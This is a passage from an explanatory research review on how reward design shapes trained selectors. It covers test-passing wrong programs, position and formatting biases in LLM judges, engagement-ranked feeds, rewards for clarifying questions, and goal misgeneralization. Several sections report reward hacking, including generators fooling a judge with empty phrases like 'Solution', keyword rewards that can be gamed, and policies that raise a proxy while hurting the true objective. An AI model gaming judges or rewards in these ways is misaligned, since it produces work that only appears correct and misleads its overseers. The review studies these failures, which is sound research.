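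When some problems are harder than others, more attempts can lower the accuracy of the selected programs. Take a set in which 70% of problems are easy, with c = 0.60 and f = 0.01, and 30% are hard, with c = 0.01 and f = 0.05. Let a correct program be worth 1, a wrong program that passes −4, and no program 0:

| Maximum attempts | Share of selected programs that are wrong | Average value per problem |
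|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 7% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 15% | 0.20 |
| 30 | 23% | −0.16 |

After three attempts, the system has a passing program for 94% of the easy problems. Nearly all later gains come from hard problems, where five of every six passing programs are wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. When the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing was free. When the harm was great enough, the best limit was zero. Errors increased much more slowly with further attempts for the Code Llama and Command model families than for the others, and the researchers could not explain why.

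The bugs were ordinary. One problem asked for the positive numbers in a list, and a selected program converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Other programs failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs. Programs that passed only the original tests also followed instructions about naming and comments less well than correct programs did, so their code was worse in general.

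How often wrong programs pass depends on who wrote the tests and why. Contest organisers, unlike most software developers, write tests to catch wrong solutions. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) cites an older study of automatic repair by Martinez and colleagues, in which only 11 of 84 test-passing repairs were correct. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) gives a much lower figure for LiveCodeBench, whose problems come from programming contests. Of 216 repairs that passed the tests but differed from the reference solution, a further check found four (1.85%) to be wrong. For whole programs, the paper reports a rate of 6.5% in a sample of 101.

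*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes two weaknesses in the developers' tests behind SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs. Some tests never run the code that a repair changes, and others run it but accept behaviour that is only superficially right. *SWE-ABS* generates plausible but wrong repairs that pass the existing tests to find these gaps, then writes new tests that reject them. A selector relying on the old tests could not distinguish these wrong repairs from correct ones.

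### Judges swayed by order, style or empty phrases

Where no test exists, a language model often judges the outputs. In mathematics, *The Majority is not always right* found that selecting answers with reward models was often worse than taking a vote. Other studies have looked for specific features that influence a judge without improving the answer.

One measured failure is that a judge's verdict can depend on the order in which it sees the candidates. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges compare 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, swapping the order changed the winner in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Picking at random would change the winner half the time, so DeepSeek-V3.1 was no more consistent than chance on these pairs. The rate also depends on how close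 the summaries are in quality.

Long lists seem to make position bias worse. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), language models chose among as many as 160 candidates. As the list grew, their choices moved towards its start, although right answers were equally common at every position. Numbering the candidates backwards made little difference, so the cause was probably their order rather than their numbers.

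Other tests found almost no effect of order. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured a position bias of 0.04 or less in all five of its judges. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), judges ranked five answers at a time, and the answer in each position won between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time; an even split would be 20%.

Part of the disagreement may come from averaging. A judge that picks whichever candidate comes first on some pairs, and whichever comes second on equally many others, has no position bias on average, even though all of those verdicts depend only on the order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports something similar for the order of the grading criteria in a judge's instructions. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average bias of the judges tested, yet reordering the criteria changed its top-ranked candidate on 21% to 38% of prompts.

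*Judging the Judges* found that formatting had a much larger effect than order. Judges saw the same content as plain prose and with markdown, the markup that produces headings and bullet points, and four of the five strongly favoured markdown. In a small sample of 30 of these pairs, two people preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

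For a trained selector, a bias towards formatting is probably more dangerous than a bias towards a position. If the training program shuffles the candidates, the better one comes first as often as last, so always choosing the first earns no extra reward. *Writing-Zero* (2025) offers some evidence for this. It describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to score two pieces of writing against each other. The model at first favoured the later text, but its preference moved close to an even split during training. Shuffling doesn't remove the reward for a formatting bias, because formatting moves with the candidate. If the judge that supplies the reward favours markdown, a selector can raise its reward by favouring markdown too.

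*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known failure of a judge during training, which occurred while training a generator. The generator was trained on reasoning problems, and Qwen2.5-72B supplied the reward by comparing each response with a known answer. Training collapsed as the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of phrases such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the judge kept marking as correct.

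They then tested ten empty responses, including a single space and a colon, on a range of judges. On a set of questions from many subjects, the judges accepted them this often:

| Judge | Average acceptance | Most successful response |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| Claude-4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| GPT-o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |

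All of these models are now old, and the trick seldom worked on the strongest ones. Size alone did not protect a model, since the trick worked far better on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model than on the one with 7 billion. Zhao and colleagues largely removed the weakness from two Qwen models by training them on 20,000 additional examples, each consisting of a solution's opening sentence labeled "wrong". After this training, the smaller model's grades still closely matched those of human graders.

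A selector could not have caused this collapse by itself, because it does not write the responses. This flaw in the judge has no effect when every candidate is a full attempt at the problem, but it would matter if some candidates stopped after their opening words.

### Feeds that select for engagement

Social media feeds are also selectors, with far more candidates to choose from. In 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would repost a tweet, reply to it or linger on it for two minutes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's choices with what users said they wanted. The study audited engagement-based ranking and did not test reinforcement learning.

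Researchers recruited 806 American users for the audit in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the feed would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Users then answered questions about all the tweets, mixed together in random order. Users were not randomly assigned to use one feed or the other over time, so the audit measures the selection itself and not its long-term effects.

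Tweets selected by Twitter's engagement-based feed expressed more anger than the most recent tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24). Readers also felt worse about their opponents after reading them (0.17). When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users rated the selected tweets only slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, and rated the selected political tweets lower than the recent ones, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed, so selection raised the proxy even though users said they valued the selected political tweets less.

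Users' stated preferences are also an imperfect measure of a good feed. Milli and colleagues re-ranked the roughly 20 tweets per person by the users' own answers, which reduced anger and partisanship, but mainly by removing tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

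Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) ran a follow-up study with 715 American users after Twitter had become X, reported in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. A language model labelled posts for 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring. The values in posts from followed accounts matched users' own values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values that the feed promoted among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own values. This correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though a repeat of the study found a slightly positive figure for Republicans.

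Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People mostly liked and reposted things that agreed with their values, but their replies agreed much less, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values. Code that the company published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If this explanation is right, the weights are partly at fault, and lowering the weight on replies would help even if engagement remained the measure. The researchers have not tested this experimentally, and replies were only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded.

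A feed's reward can also cover too short a time. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, found that the podcasts Spotify users were most likely to try were often not the ones they kept listening to. They added a prediction of whether a recommendation would start a lasting habit. In one randomised comparison, listening that came from recommendations rose by 81% over 60 days among the affected users. That figure does not cover all their listening, and more listening does not necessarily mean more satisfaction. Still, the result shows that optimising only for the next click can greatly reduce longer-term listening, which the company itself wants to increase.

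### How much of this concerns trained selectors?

Very little of the evidence comes from selectors trained by reinforcement learning. The robot and unit-test studies used fixed rules, nearly all the judges were prompted or supervised models, and the Twitter and X audits examined rankings by predicted engagement. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) noted that social media sites still relied mostly on ordinary machine learning, though Google was moving towards reinforcement learning. The model in *Writing-Zero* comes closest to a trained selector, and its main measured bias shrank during training. Spotify's system is a borderline case, since Maystre and colleagues describe it as a single step of reinforcement learning from past records, but its predictions came from separately trained models.

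The recommenders that did use reinforcement learning were mostly tested in ways that could not reveal a misspecified reward. YouTube judged its REINFORCE recommender mainly by viewing time, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). A later YouTube experiment, described in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), trained a model to predict users' total engagement over several days and ranked videos by that prediction. Its stated objective was again engagement. Neither measure would have shown a divergence between viewing time and satisfaction.

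*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* includes a slightly more independent check of how often several recommenders retrieved items with poor long-term results. The REINFORCE recommender retrieved them less often than a supervised model that imitated every past choice. But a supervised model that imitated only the good choices seemed to avoid them too, so the improvement did not depend on reinforcement learning.

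Toshniwal and colleagues used correctness both to reward and to test their mathematics selectors. Their closest case to a mismatch between reward and test was a selector trained on code and then used on mathematics. With candidates from Qwen3-4B, it solved 67.1% of the AIME25 problems, compared with 72.6% for a majority vote, and scored 47.9% on HMMT25, compared with 50.0% for the vote. Although this tested a change of subject rather than a flaw in the reward, it shows that the trained selector was worse than a simple rule outside its own field.

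The clearest test against a separate objective is the human comparison at Yuanbao Search, whose selector had learned from a language model's scores. The result was favourable, but the test covered only the finished system, so it could not show whether an earlier version from the same training had given better answers.

In simulations by Pan and colleagues, policies often did worse on the intended objective as they became more capable. In one, a policy controlled a car joining a highway, and its reward was the average speed of all traffic. Small networks learned to merge smoothly, but larger ones learned to stop the car before it merged, which kept highway traffic moving fast and left the car's passengers stuck. In four of the nine cases, performance on the intended objective dropped suddenly and sharply as the network grew, while the proxy reward rose. No one has run a comparable experiment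 with selectors, training them at increasing sizes on a flawed reward and measuring the intended objective.

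## How does the reward decide which interpretation is chosen?

Two selectors can assign the same probability to each reading of a request and still choose different readings because they learned from different rewards. The reward determines how bad each mistake is, whether the system may return several readings, and whether it should ask the user first.

### The same beliefs under different rewards

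Suppose a user writes "Delete the drafts and the reports from last year." As in the film query, "from last year" may apply to both items or only to the nearer one. Reading A deletes every draft, plus last year's reports. Reading B deletes only last year's drafts and last year's reports. Suppose A has probability 0.6 and B has probability 0.4.

If a match with the user's meaning earns 1 and anything else earns 0, choosing A earns 0.6 on average and choosing B earns 0.4, so training favours A. But the two possible mistakes do unequal harm, as in the earlier example of a program that deletes files. Wrongly choosing A destroys drafts that the user wanted to keep, while wrongly choosing B leaves some drafts that the user can still delete later. If a match earns 1, wrongly choosing A costs 5 and wrongly choosing B costs 1, the averages are:

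A: 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4

B: 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2

Training now favours B, although A is still the more likely interpretation. In general, if the penalty is a for wrongly choosing A and b for wrongly choosing B, A is the better choice only when its probability exceeds (1 + a)/(2 + a + b). This threshold is 0.75 here, compared with 0.5 when the penalties are equal.

A third kind of reward is based on coverage, meaning whether the output includes the interpretation the user had in mind. Returning both interpretations then always receives a reward of 1. This works for the film query, where the system can show two lists. For the deletion request, the system can't both delete a file and keep it, so it would have to show the two sets of files before acting.

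| Reward | A only | B only | Both | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a match, 0 otherwise | 0.6 | 0.4 | – | A |
| 1 for a match, −5 for a wrong A, −1 for a wrong B | −1.4 | −0.2 | – | B |
| 1 if the output includes the intended reading | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | Both |
| The same, divided by the number of readings returned | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | A |

Dividing the reward by the number of readings listed reverses the result for coverage. The reward for a list is then the average probability of its readings, which can't exceed the reward for listing only the likeliest one.

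A trained selector learns average rewards that include these penalties, so if the designers later change the penalty for a wrong deletion from 5 to 2, they generally have to retrain the selector.

### When asking beats answering

A clarifying question can be one more candidate in the set. Let a right answer earn 1, a wrong answer −1, and a question cost c. If the likeliest reading has probability p, answering at once earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. If the user's reply always settles the matter, asking first earns 1 − c. Asking is therefore better when 1 − c > 2p − 1, which simplifies to:

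c < 2(1 − p)

With p = 0.6, asking pays at any cost below 0.8. With a cost of 0.1, it pays whenever p is below 0.95.

Many replies don't fully settle which interpretation is right. If a reply only raises the probability of a right answer from p to q, asking is worthwhile only when c < 2(q − p), where c is the penalty for asking. For example, if one reply in ten misleads the system, q is 0.9, and a question with a penalty of 0.1 is worth asking only when p is below 0.85.

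The highest acceptable cost also depends on the other parts of the reward. These are the values for p = 0.6 and a reply that settles the matter:

| Reward for answering | Best choice without asking | Its average reward | Asking pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if right, −1 if wrong | A | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 if right, 0 if wrong | A | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 if right, −5 for a wrong A, −1 for a wrong B | B | −0.2 | 1.2 |
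| 1 if right, and the user can correct a wrong answer at a cost of 0.2 | A | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 1 if the output includes the intended reading | Both | 1 | 0 |

If asking a question carries a penalty of 0.1, it is worthwhile in the first three cases but not in the last two. If users can easily correct a wrong answer, guessing is better than asking. If listing both readings carries no penalty, asking is never worthwhile.

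### A selector trained to ask or answer

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) trains a selector on nearly the same problem. Its system handles requests from shopping dialogues in which a customer refers to an item, for example by asking how highly rated "that one" is. The system has a list of items the customer might mean, with their brands, prices, sizes and positions but not their colours. It can name an item or ask about one attribute, up to three times. A scripted customer always replies correctly.

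At every turn, a 7-billion-parameter language model writes one question and one answer. A selector called BACE predicts the reward each would lead to and picks the one with the higher prediction. The reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and −0.1 for each question. Reinforcement learning changes only the selector, so any improvement comes from choosing better between the two candidates. The language model had already learned from examples in which a program that knew the right item asked the most useful question at each turn.

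The test contained 2,483 requests, of which 782 were ambiguous:

| Method | Average reward | Right answers | Questions per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, free to ask | 0.486 | 78.2% | 0.79 |
| Untrained model, never asks | 0.584 | 79.2% | 0 |
| Untrained model, always asks once | 0.684 | 89.2% | 1.00 |
| GRPO on the whole model | 0.926 | 98.3% | 0.39 |
| Supervised training | 0.938 | 99.0% | 0.43 |
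| Trained selector (BACE) | 0.940 | 99.2% | 0.43 |

The GRPO and BACE figures are averages over five training runs. Never asking does fairly well because more than two-thirds of the requests have only one possible item. The untrained model did worse when it was free to ask because it responded with a question to half of the clear requests and only a quarter of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions did not seek clarification. In a smaller set of dialogues, 234 of the 368 first replies that counted as questions were offers to do something, such as add an item to the cart, and only six asked which item the customer meant.

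GRPO started from the supervised model and made it slightly worse on average. Its weakest run ended at 0.881 because, late in training, the model stopped asking second questions and answered after one question in 84% of the cases that needed two or more. Khebour and Krishnaswamy point out that GRPO gives every turn of a dialogue the same credit, even when one question is useful and another is redundant. BACE learns a separate value for each turn, and its five runs all ended within 0.001 of each other. Much shorter runs were less stable, and one swung between asking and not asking.

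The trained selector beat supervised training by only 0.002. Its advantage was larger with a weaker generator trained on fewer examples, where it raised the score from 0.908 to 0.945. Part of this gain may come from extra information rather than from reinforcement learning, because a program tracks which items the replies have ruled out and gives the selector the result, while the supervised model had to infer this from the dialogue.

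More than 99% of the trained selector's decisions follow the rule of asking a question as long as more than one item remains. A programmer's one-line version of that rule would have scored almost the same. The test also makes the first decision easy, since clear requests come with a list of one item. Only the cases that need several questions test whether a policy has learned when to stop, and there are few of them. Among the 48 requests that needed three or more questions, BACE asked the right number and answered correctly in 27, compared with 23 for the supervised model.

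Khebour and Krishnaswamy never varied the penalty for asking a question, so the experiment doesn't show that the selector weighs the penalty against the benefit of asking. The penalty of 0.1 was also far from any value that would change the best choice. With two equally likely items, a question that separates them is worth asking at any penalty below 1. With four items and questions that halve the list, two questions are worthwhile at penalties of up to 0.75 each, and with eight items, three questions are worthwhile at up to 0.58 each. A selector trained with a penalty of 0.4 should therefore have learned much the same rule. To show that the reward controls the decision, an experiment would need higher penalties, or requests in which one item is much more likely than the others.

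### Changing the cost of a question

A system that keeps its beliefs separate from its reward can adapt to a new penalty without training. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, REVOIR, which applies a fixed rule to the outputs of prompted language models instead of training a selector.

REVOIR has a language model propose several things the user might mean and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. For each possible question, it simulates the user's reply, updates the weights and estimates how good its answer would then be. The expected quality of that later answer is the question's value of information. REVOIR asks the question only if this value, minus a penalty for the exchange, exceeds the value of acting now. This is the comparison in the formula above, with estimates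 in place of known probabilities.

A message's cost is zero up to a set number of words, then rises to 1 at twice that number. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues varied these word limits on a set of ambiguous questions with simulated users, and subtracted a penalty from each method's score for every question or correction. With the best limits for each penalty, REVOIR beat the alternatives at all but the smallest penalties.

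They also tested the methods when the user may correct a wrong answer. REVOIR then asked fewer questions, and its total number of questions and corrections also fell, while the total rose for every other method. The fourth row of the table above shows why asking fewer questions can be right in this case.

A model can sometimes ask good questions without being trained to do so. In simulated cooking tasks, where users have unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences when its prompt included examples from other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. But REVOIR's estimates depend on a language model's predictions about users and its scores for possible answers, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have not tested it with real people.

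### Paying for information

Some systems score a question by its information gain, which is how much it reduces uncertainty. In the deletion example, the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 amount to 0.97 bits of uncertainty, and a reply that settles which reading is meant removes all of it. If every draft in the folder is from last year, however, both readings delete the same files. The question's information gain is still 0.97 bits, but its value of information is zero because the answer doesn't change which files are deleted.

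Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two measures by building one version of REVOIR that maximises information gain and another that asks questions until its uncertainty falls below a threshold. With GPT-5.4-mini as the language model and no corrections allowed, these versions gave answers of similar quality to the original REVOIR's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) uses a different form of information gain as a training reward. Its method, CIGAsk, trains a whole language model with GRPO, so the model writes the questions and answers as well as choosing between them. In one example, a user requests a company's "operating loss carryforward" when the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019, so a good question asks which year the user means.

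After each question, a frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the reference answer twice, once with the user's reply and once without it. The reward is based on the logarithm of the ratio:

information gain = log P(reference answer | with reply) − log P(reference answer | without reply)

If the reply raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.9, the gain is log(0.9/0.4) = 0.81, which the method multiplies by 0.3. A question about the user's intentions that doesn't affect the answer gets almost no reward, so this method avoids the problem in the deletion example. But the reward can still be too high. If a reply raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.10, the gain is 2.3, which the method caps at 2. That question gets a much larger reward than the one about the year, even though the model will probably still answer wrongly.

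Information gain has another limitation as a reward, which is that a model collects it only when it asks. A model that rarely asks gets little practice. Li and colleagues therefore add a bonus based on labels that mark each training question as ambiguous or clear:

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The rewards determine how likely ambiguity must be before asking is worthwhile. If the model assigns probability q to a request being ambiguous, asking earns an average bonus of 0.3q − 0.3(1 − q), and not asking earns −0.3q. Asking is better when q exceeds one third. If not asking about a clear request earned +0.3 instead of 0, the threshold would be one half. The lower reward therefore favors asking at lower values of q. In practice, the threshold may lie between one third and one half, because GRPO partly evens out large and small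 gaps in reward.

In tests on financial questions, the bonus had the largest effect on how often the model asked:

| Training reward, in addition to answer quality | Score for answers (0 to 1) | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Information gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences may be chance, but the change in the third column is large enough that chance is hard to accept as the explanation. With only the reward for good answers, the model asked about fewer than one in ten ambiguous questions, even though that reward should in principle be enough, since asking leads to better answers. The version with both rewards gave the best answers but also asked the most needless questions. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile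 depends on how much a needless question burdens the user, which the answer score doesn't include.

When the model under training, rather than the frozen copy, estimated the probabilities, the score for answers fell to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous questions. Li and colleagues suggest that in that setup the reward shifts whenever the model does.

### Paying for the look of a good question

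Other rewards judge the wording of a clarifying question, and these are easier to satisfy without helping the user. *Clarify or Answer* (Cao, Wen and Wang, 2026) studies questions about pictures that lack a necessary fact, such as whether driving on the left is allowed when the picture doesn't show the country. Supervised training taught the system when to ask. Reinforcement learning trained only the model that writes the clarifying question, so that model is a generator.

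The reward for a question has five parts:

| Part | Condition for the highest reward | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Ends in a question mark and has fewer than 50 words | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Relevance | Fits a sentence pattern and contains a listed keyword | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| Resolution | The reply changes the system's final answer | −0.3 to 0.5 |
| Novelty | Shares few words with the original question | −0.3 to 0.3 |
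| Similarity | Resembles a reference question, according to GPT-4o | 0 to 1 |

For questions about time, the keywords include "time", "current", "morning" and "afternoon". In one example, the picture shows a twelve-hour clock and the user wants the time in 24-hour form, so it would be useful to ask whether it is morning or afternoon. A model without this training instead asked "What is the current time on a 24-hour clock?", which repeats the user's question. That question would still have received part of the reward, because it contains two of the keywords and has the right format.

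A subtler flaw is that the resolution part gives 0.5 when the reply changes the answer, even if the new answer is wrong. A question that leads the system away from a correct guess therefore gets the same reward as one that corrects a mistake.

Cao and colleagues report no such exploitation, and their trained models wrote better questions. In the researchers' own ratings of a sample, the score of the largest model's questions rose from 0.50 to 0.88. Removing the keyword part of the reward lowered the score of the smallest model's questions on the automatic measure from 0.248 to 0.126. Keywords supply at most 0.3 of a possible 2.6, and a useless question usually loses points on the other parts. A crude proxy can evidently help when it is a small share of the reward and the other parts penalise the obvious ways to exploit it, but the same keyword rule would be a poor guide if it were the whole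 reward.

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to book hotels, restaurants and trains with a two-part reward. The first part rewards the correct format, in which a passage of reasoning precedes a marked clarifying question. The second is a language model's rating of the question for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The model gets no reward for completing the booking and no penalty for a needless question. The cost c in the rule above is zero or even negative, so the reward never favours answering at once.

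The model nevertheless improved at the real task. With simulated customers, it completed 46.2% of tasks, compared with 25.6% before training, and the average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. The training dialogues had all been chosen for their ambiguity, which may be why rewarding questions did no visible harm. Acikgoz and colleagues warn that in other settings the lack of a penalty could encourage reward hacking through long or repetitive questions. A model trained on preferred and rejected dialogues, without GRPO, completed 45.7% of tasks, so the result is weak evidence that reinforcement learning in particular helped.

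### Paying for coverage

Saparina and Lapata train a model to list the readings of a request, each with its own answer, so that the user can pick one instead of answering a clarifying question. The model generates the readings rather than selecting among given candidates, but a selector allowed to return several candidates could learn from the same reward.

The reward depends on how many correct answers the training data contain. If there are several, the reward is recall, the share of them that the model's list includes. If there is only one, the reward is precision, the share of the model's answers that are correct. (For answers in ordinary language, partial word overlap earns partial credit.)

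One test passage says that Silesia was ruled first by Greater Moravia, then by Bohemia, and later by Poland and the Holy Roman Empire. After a question about Bohemia, the user asks "What other state ruled it?" The dataset includes three valid answers. A model receives a reward of 1/3 for listing one of them and 1 for listing all three. If a question has only one valid answer, the model receives 1 for listing it alone and 1/3 for listing it with two other answers.

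Recall does not penalize wrong additions. On an ambiguous question, a model that lists five readings, two of them valid, can earn as much as one that lists only the valid two. Only the clear questions in the training data discourage extra readings, so their share affects how many readings the model learns to list. Suppose a model can't tell whether a question has one valid answer or two, and puts the probability of two at q. Listing two answers that include every valid one has an expected reward of q + 0.5(1 − q). Listing one valid answer has an expected reward of 0.5q + (1 − q). Listing two is better whenever q exceeds one half.

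In the conversational data, only 11% of training questions were ambiguous. Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous ones until they made up 75%. When it is unclear whether a question is ambiguous, a model trained on the original mix will probably give one answer, while a model trained on the new mix will probably give two. Changing the mix of training examples can therefore have a similar effect to changing the reward.

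| | Database questions: all valid answers found (ambiguous) | Database questions: precision (clear) | Conversation: all valid answers found (ambiguous) | Conversation: precision (clear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 4 billion parameters | 3.8% | 18.8% | 45.5% | 40.6% |
| Untrained, 235 billion parameters | 18.3% | 57.8% | 45.5% | 42.1% |
| Supervised training, 4 billion | 58.8% | 74.7% | 20.3% | 70.6% |
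| Reinforcement learning, 4 billion | 74.1% | 74.7% | 61.0% | 40.7% |

On database questions, the model trained by reinforcement learning found every valid answer to 74.1% of the ambiguous questions and was as precise as the supervised model on clear ones. In conversation, it covered more readings but also gave many unnecessary ones. About three in five of its answers to clear questions did not match the reference, the same proportion as before training. The supervised model had the opposite fault, usually giving a single answer. Its training examples were also mostly ambiguous, so the mix alone doesn't explain the extra readings.

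Saparina and Lapata suggest that the database reward worked better because running a query shows exactly whether its result is right, whereas word overlap is a rough measure. They judge extra readings preferable to a silent wrong guess where safety matters, but the reward for clear questions reflects a different judgement, since it halves when a model adds one wrong reading.

The trained model also generalized to a second collection of database questions that it had not trained on. It found every valid answer for 49.1% of them, compared with 9.1% for supervised training and 38.2% for the much larger untrained model. Because some training questions have "Unknown" among their valid answers, the model learned to list "Unknown" more often than it should, sometimes with "The question is ambiguous" as the interpretation.

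### Whose reading counts as correct?

All these rewards depend on someone's record of what a request means. If an ambiguous request has only one recorded reading, a reward for matching it treats every other reading as a mistake. Saparina and Lapata's reward classifies such a request as clear because it counts the recorded answers, so a model that lists a second, equally valid reading loses half its reward. They note that standard database collections often record a single query where several are plausible, so a model trained on such data would learn to leave out valid readings.

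When a selector must choose one reading and can't tell requests apart, it learns to choose the reading that labellers chose most often. Suppose labellers chose reading A for 700 of 1,000 indistinguishable requests like the one about drafts and reports, and reading B for the other 300. If the selector picks A with probability s, its average reward is 0.7s + 0.3(1 − s), which is highest at s = 1, so training pushes it towards choosing A every time. Supervised training with the usual cross-entropy loss would instead settle at a probability of 0.7 for A, which preserves the evidence that people disagree. A system could use that probability to decide when to ask for clarification.

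Now suppose that only 40% of the actual users mean A. The selector misreads the other 60%, but it still scores 70% on a test labeled by the people who labeled the training data, so neither the training reward nor the test score reveals the problem. More labels from those people would not help, because they don't represent the actual users.

The record may not reflect anyone's opinion. Khebour and Krishnaswamy needed one correct item for each ambiguous request, and the original dialogues didn't always supply one. This is how they determined it for the 782 ambiguous requests in the test:

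| Source of the "correct" item | Requests |
|---|---|
| A later turn of the dialogue identifies one item | 380 (49%) |
| A later turn narrows the choice to two, and the first counts as correct | 248 (32%) |
| No later turn narrows the choice, so a program picks an item at random | 154 (20%) |

In about half of the cases, the rewarded item may not be the one the customer meant. This has little effect on a test of whether the selector can ask useful questions, because the scripted customer answers every question as if the rewarded item were the intended one. The trained selector was right in 97.6% of the cases with a single identified item and 97.1% of the others. The same labels would be a much worse guide for a selector that had to answer without asking. It would learn nothing from random labels, and if the labels always took the first of two items, it could learn to prefer whichever item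 comes first in the records.

Other systems get the correct interpretation from different sources. For the voice assistant described earlier, it was the one the existing system had chosen, provided the user didn't object. For the picture questions, GPT-4o drafted the reference questions and the researchers reviewed them, so the similarity reward reflects what GPT-4o and the researchers identified as missing.

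When the model asks a question, it leaves part of this decision to the user, whose reply determines the reading. But the labels still influence which requests lead to a question. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their bonus relies on the annotators' view of what is ambiguous, and that the model may work less well for some groups of users who phrase things differently. If a phrase has one obvious meaning to the annotators and another to some users, the annotators will label it as clear. The model then loses 0.3 for asking about it, and those users get an answer based on a meaning they didn't intend.

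## What does the selector learn when the reward fits two objectives?

A selector can learn the wrong rule even when its reward scores every training case correctly. This can happen because of underspecification, where two or more objectives earn the same reward in training, so the reward can't determine which one the selector learns. Most of the failures above began instead with a reward or verifier that gave some candidates the wrong score. The ambiguity here is in the training data, while in the film query it was in the user's request.

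### Two rules with the same reward

Suppose a selector chooses between two answers and receives 1 for the correct one and 0 for the wrong one:

| Case | Answer A | Answer B | "Choose the correct answer" picks | "Choose the longest answer" picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | Correct, 220 words | Wrong, 90 words | A | A |
| Training 2 | Wrong, 130 words | Correct, 310 words | B | B |
| Training 3 | Correct, 180 words | Wrong, 150 words | A | A |
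| New | Wrong, 260 words | Correct, 70 words | B | A |

Both rules earn full reward in training and differ only in the new case. More training cases of the same kind would not distinguish between them, and neither would a test set from the same source. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives a medical example. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain, and then do worse on patients who have not yet been treated.

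The best-known case in reinforcement learning is a game-playing agent from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Langosco, Koch and colleagues. The agent received a reward for collecting a coin, which always stood at the right end of the level. It learned to run right rather than seek the coin, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. The reward was only for the coin, so a designer checking the training levels would have found no error in it.

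### How the starting model and the data decide

Take a small selector that measures two features of each answer, one that reflects correctness and one that reflects length. An answer's score is w₁ times the correctness feature plus w₂ times the length feature. In every training case, the correct answer leads by a on correctness and by b on length. The selector therefore picks it with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−w₁a − w₂b)), and the expected reward J equals p. The gradients for the two weights are:

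∂J/∂w₁ = p(1 − p)a

∂J/∂w₂ = p(1 − p)b

Both weights grow, in the ratio a to b, whichever rule the designer had in mind. Length is usually easier to detect than correctness, so let a = 1 and b = 2. In new cases, where the wrong answer is the longer one, the selector does the following:

| Starting weights | Amount of training | Correct in training cases | Correct in new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ = 0, w₂ = 0 | None | 50% | 50% |
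| w₁ = 0, w₂ = 0 | Until 99% correct | 99% | 6% |
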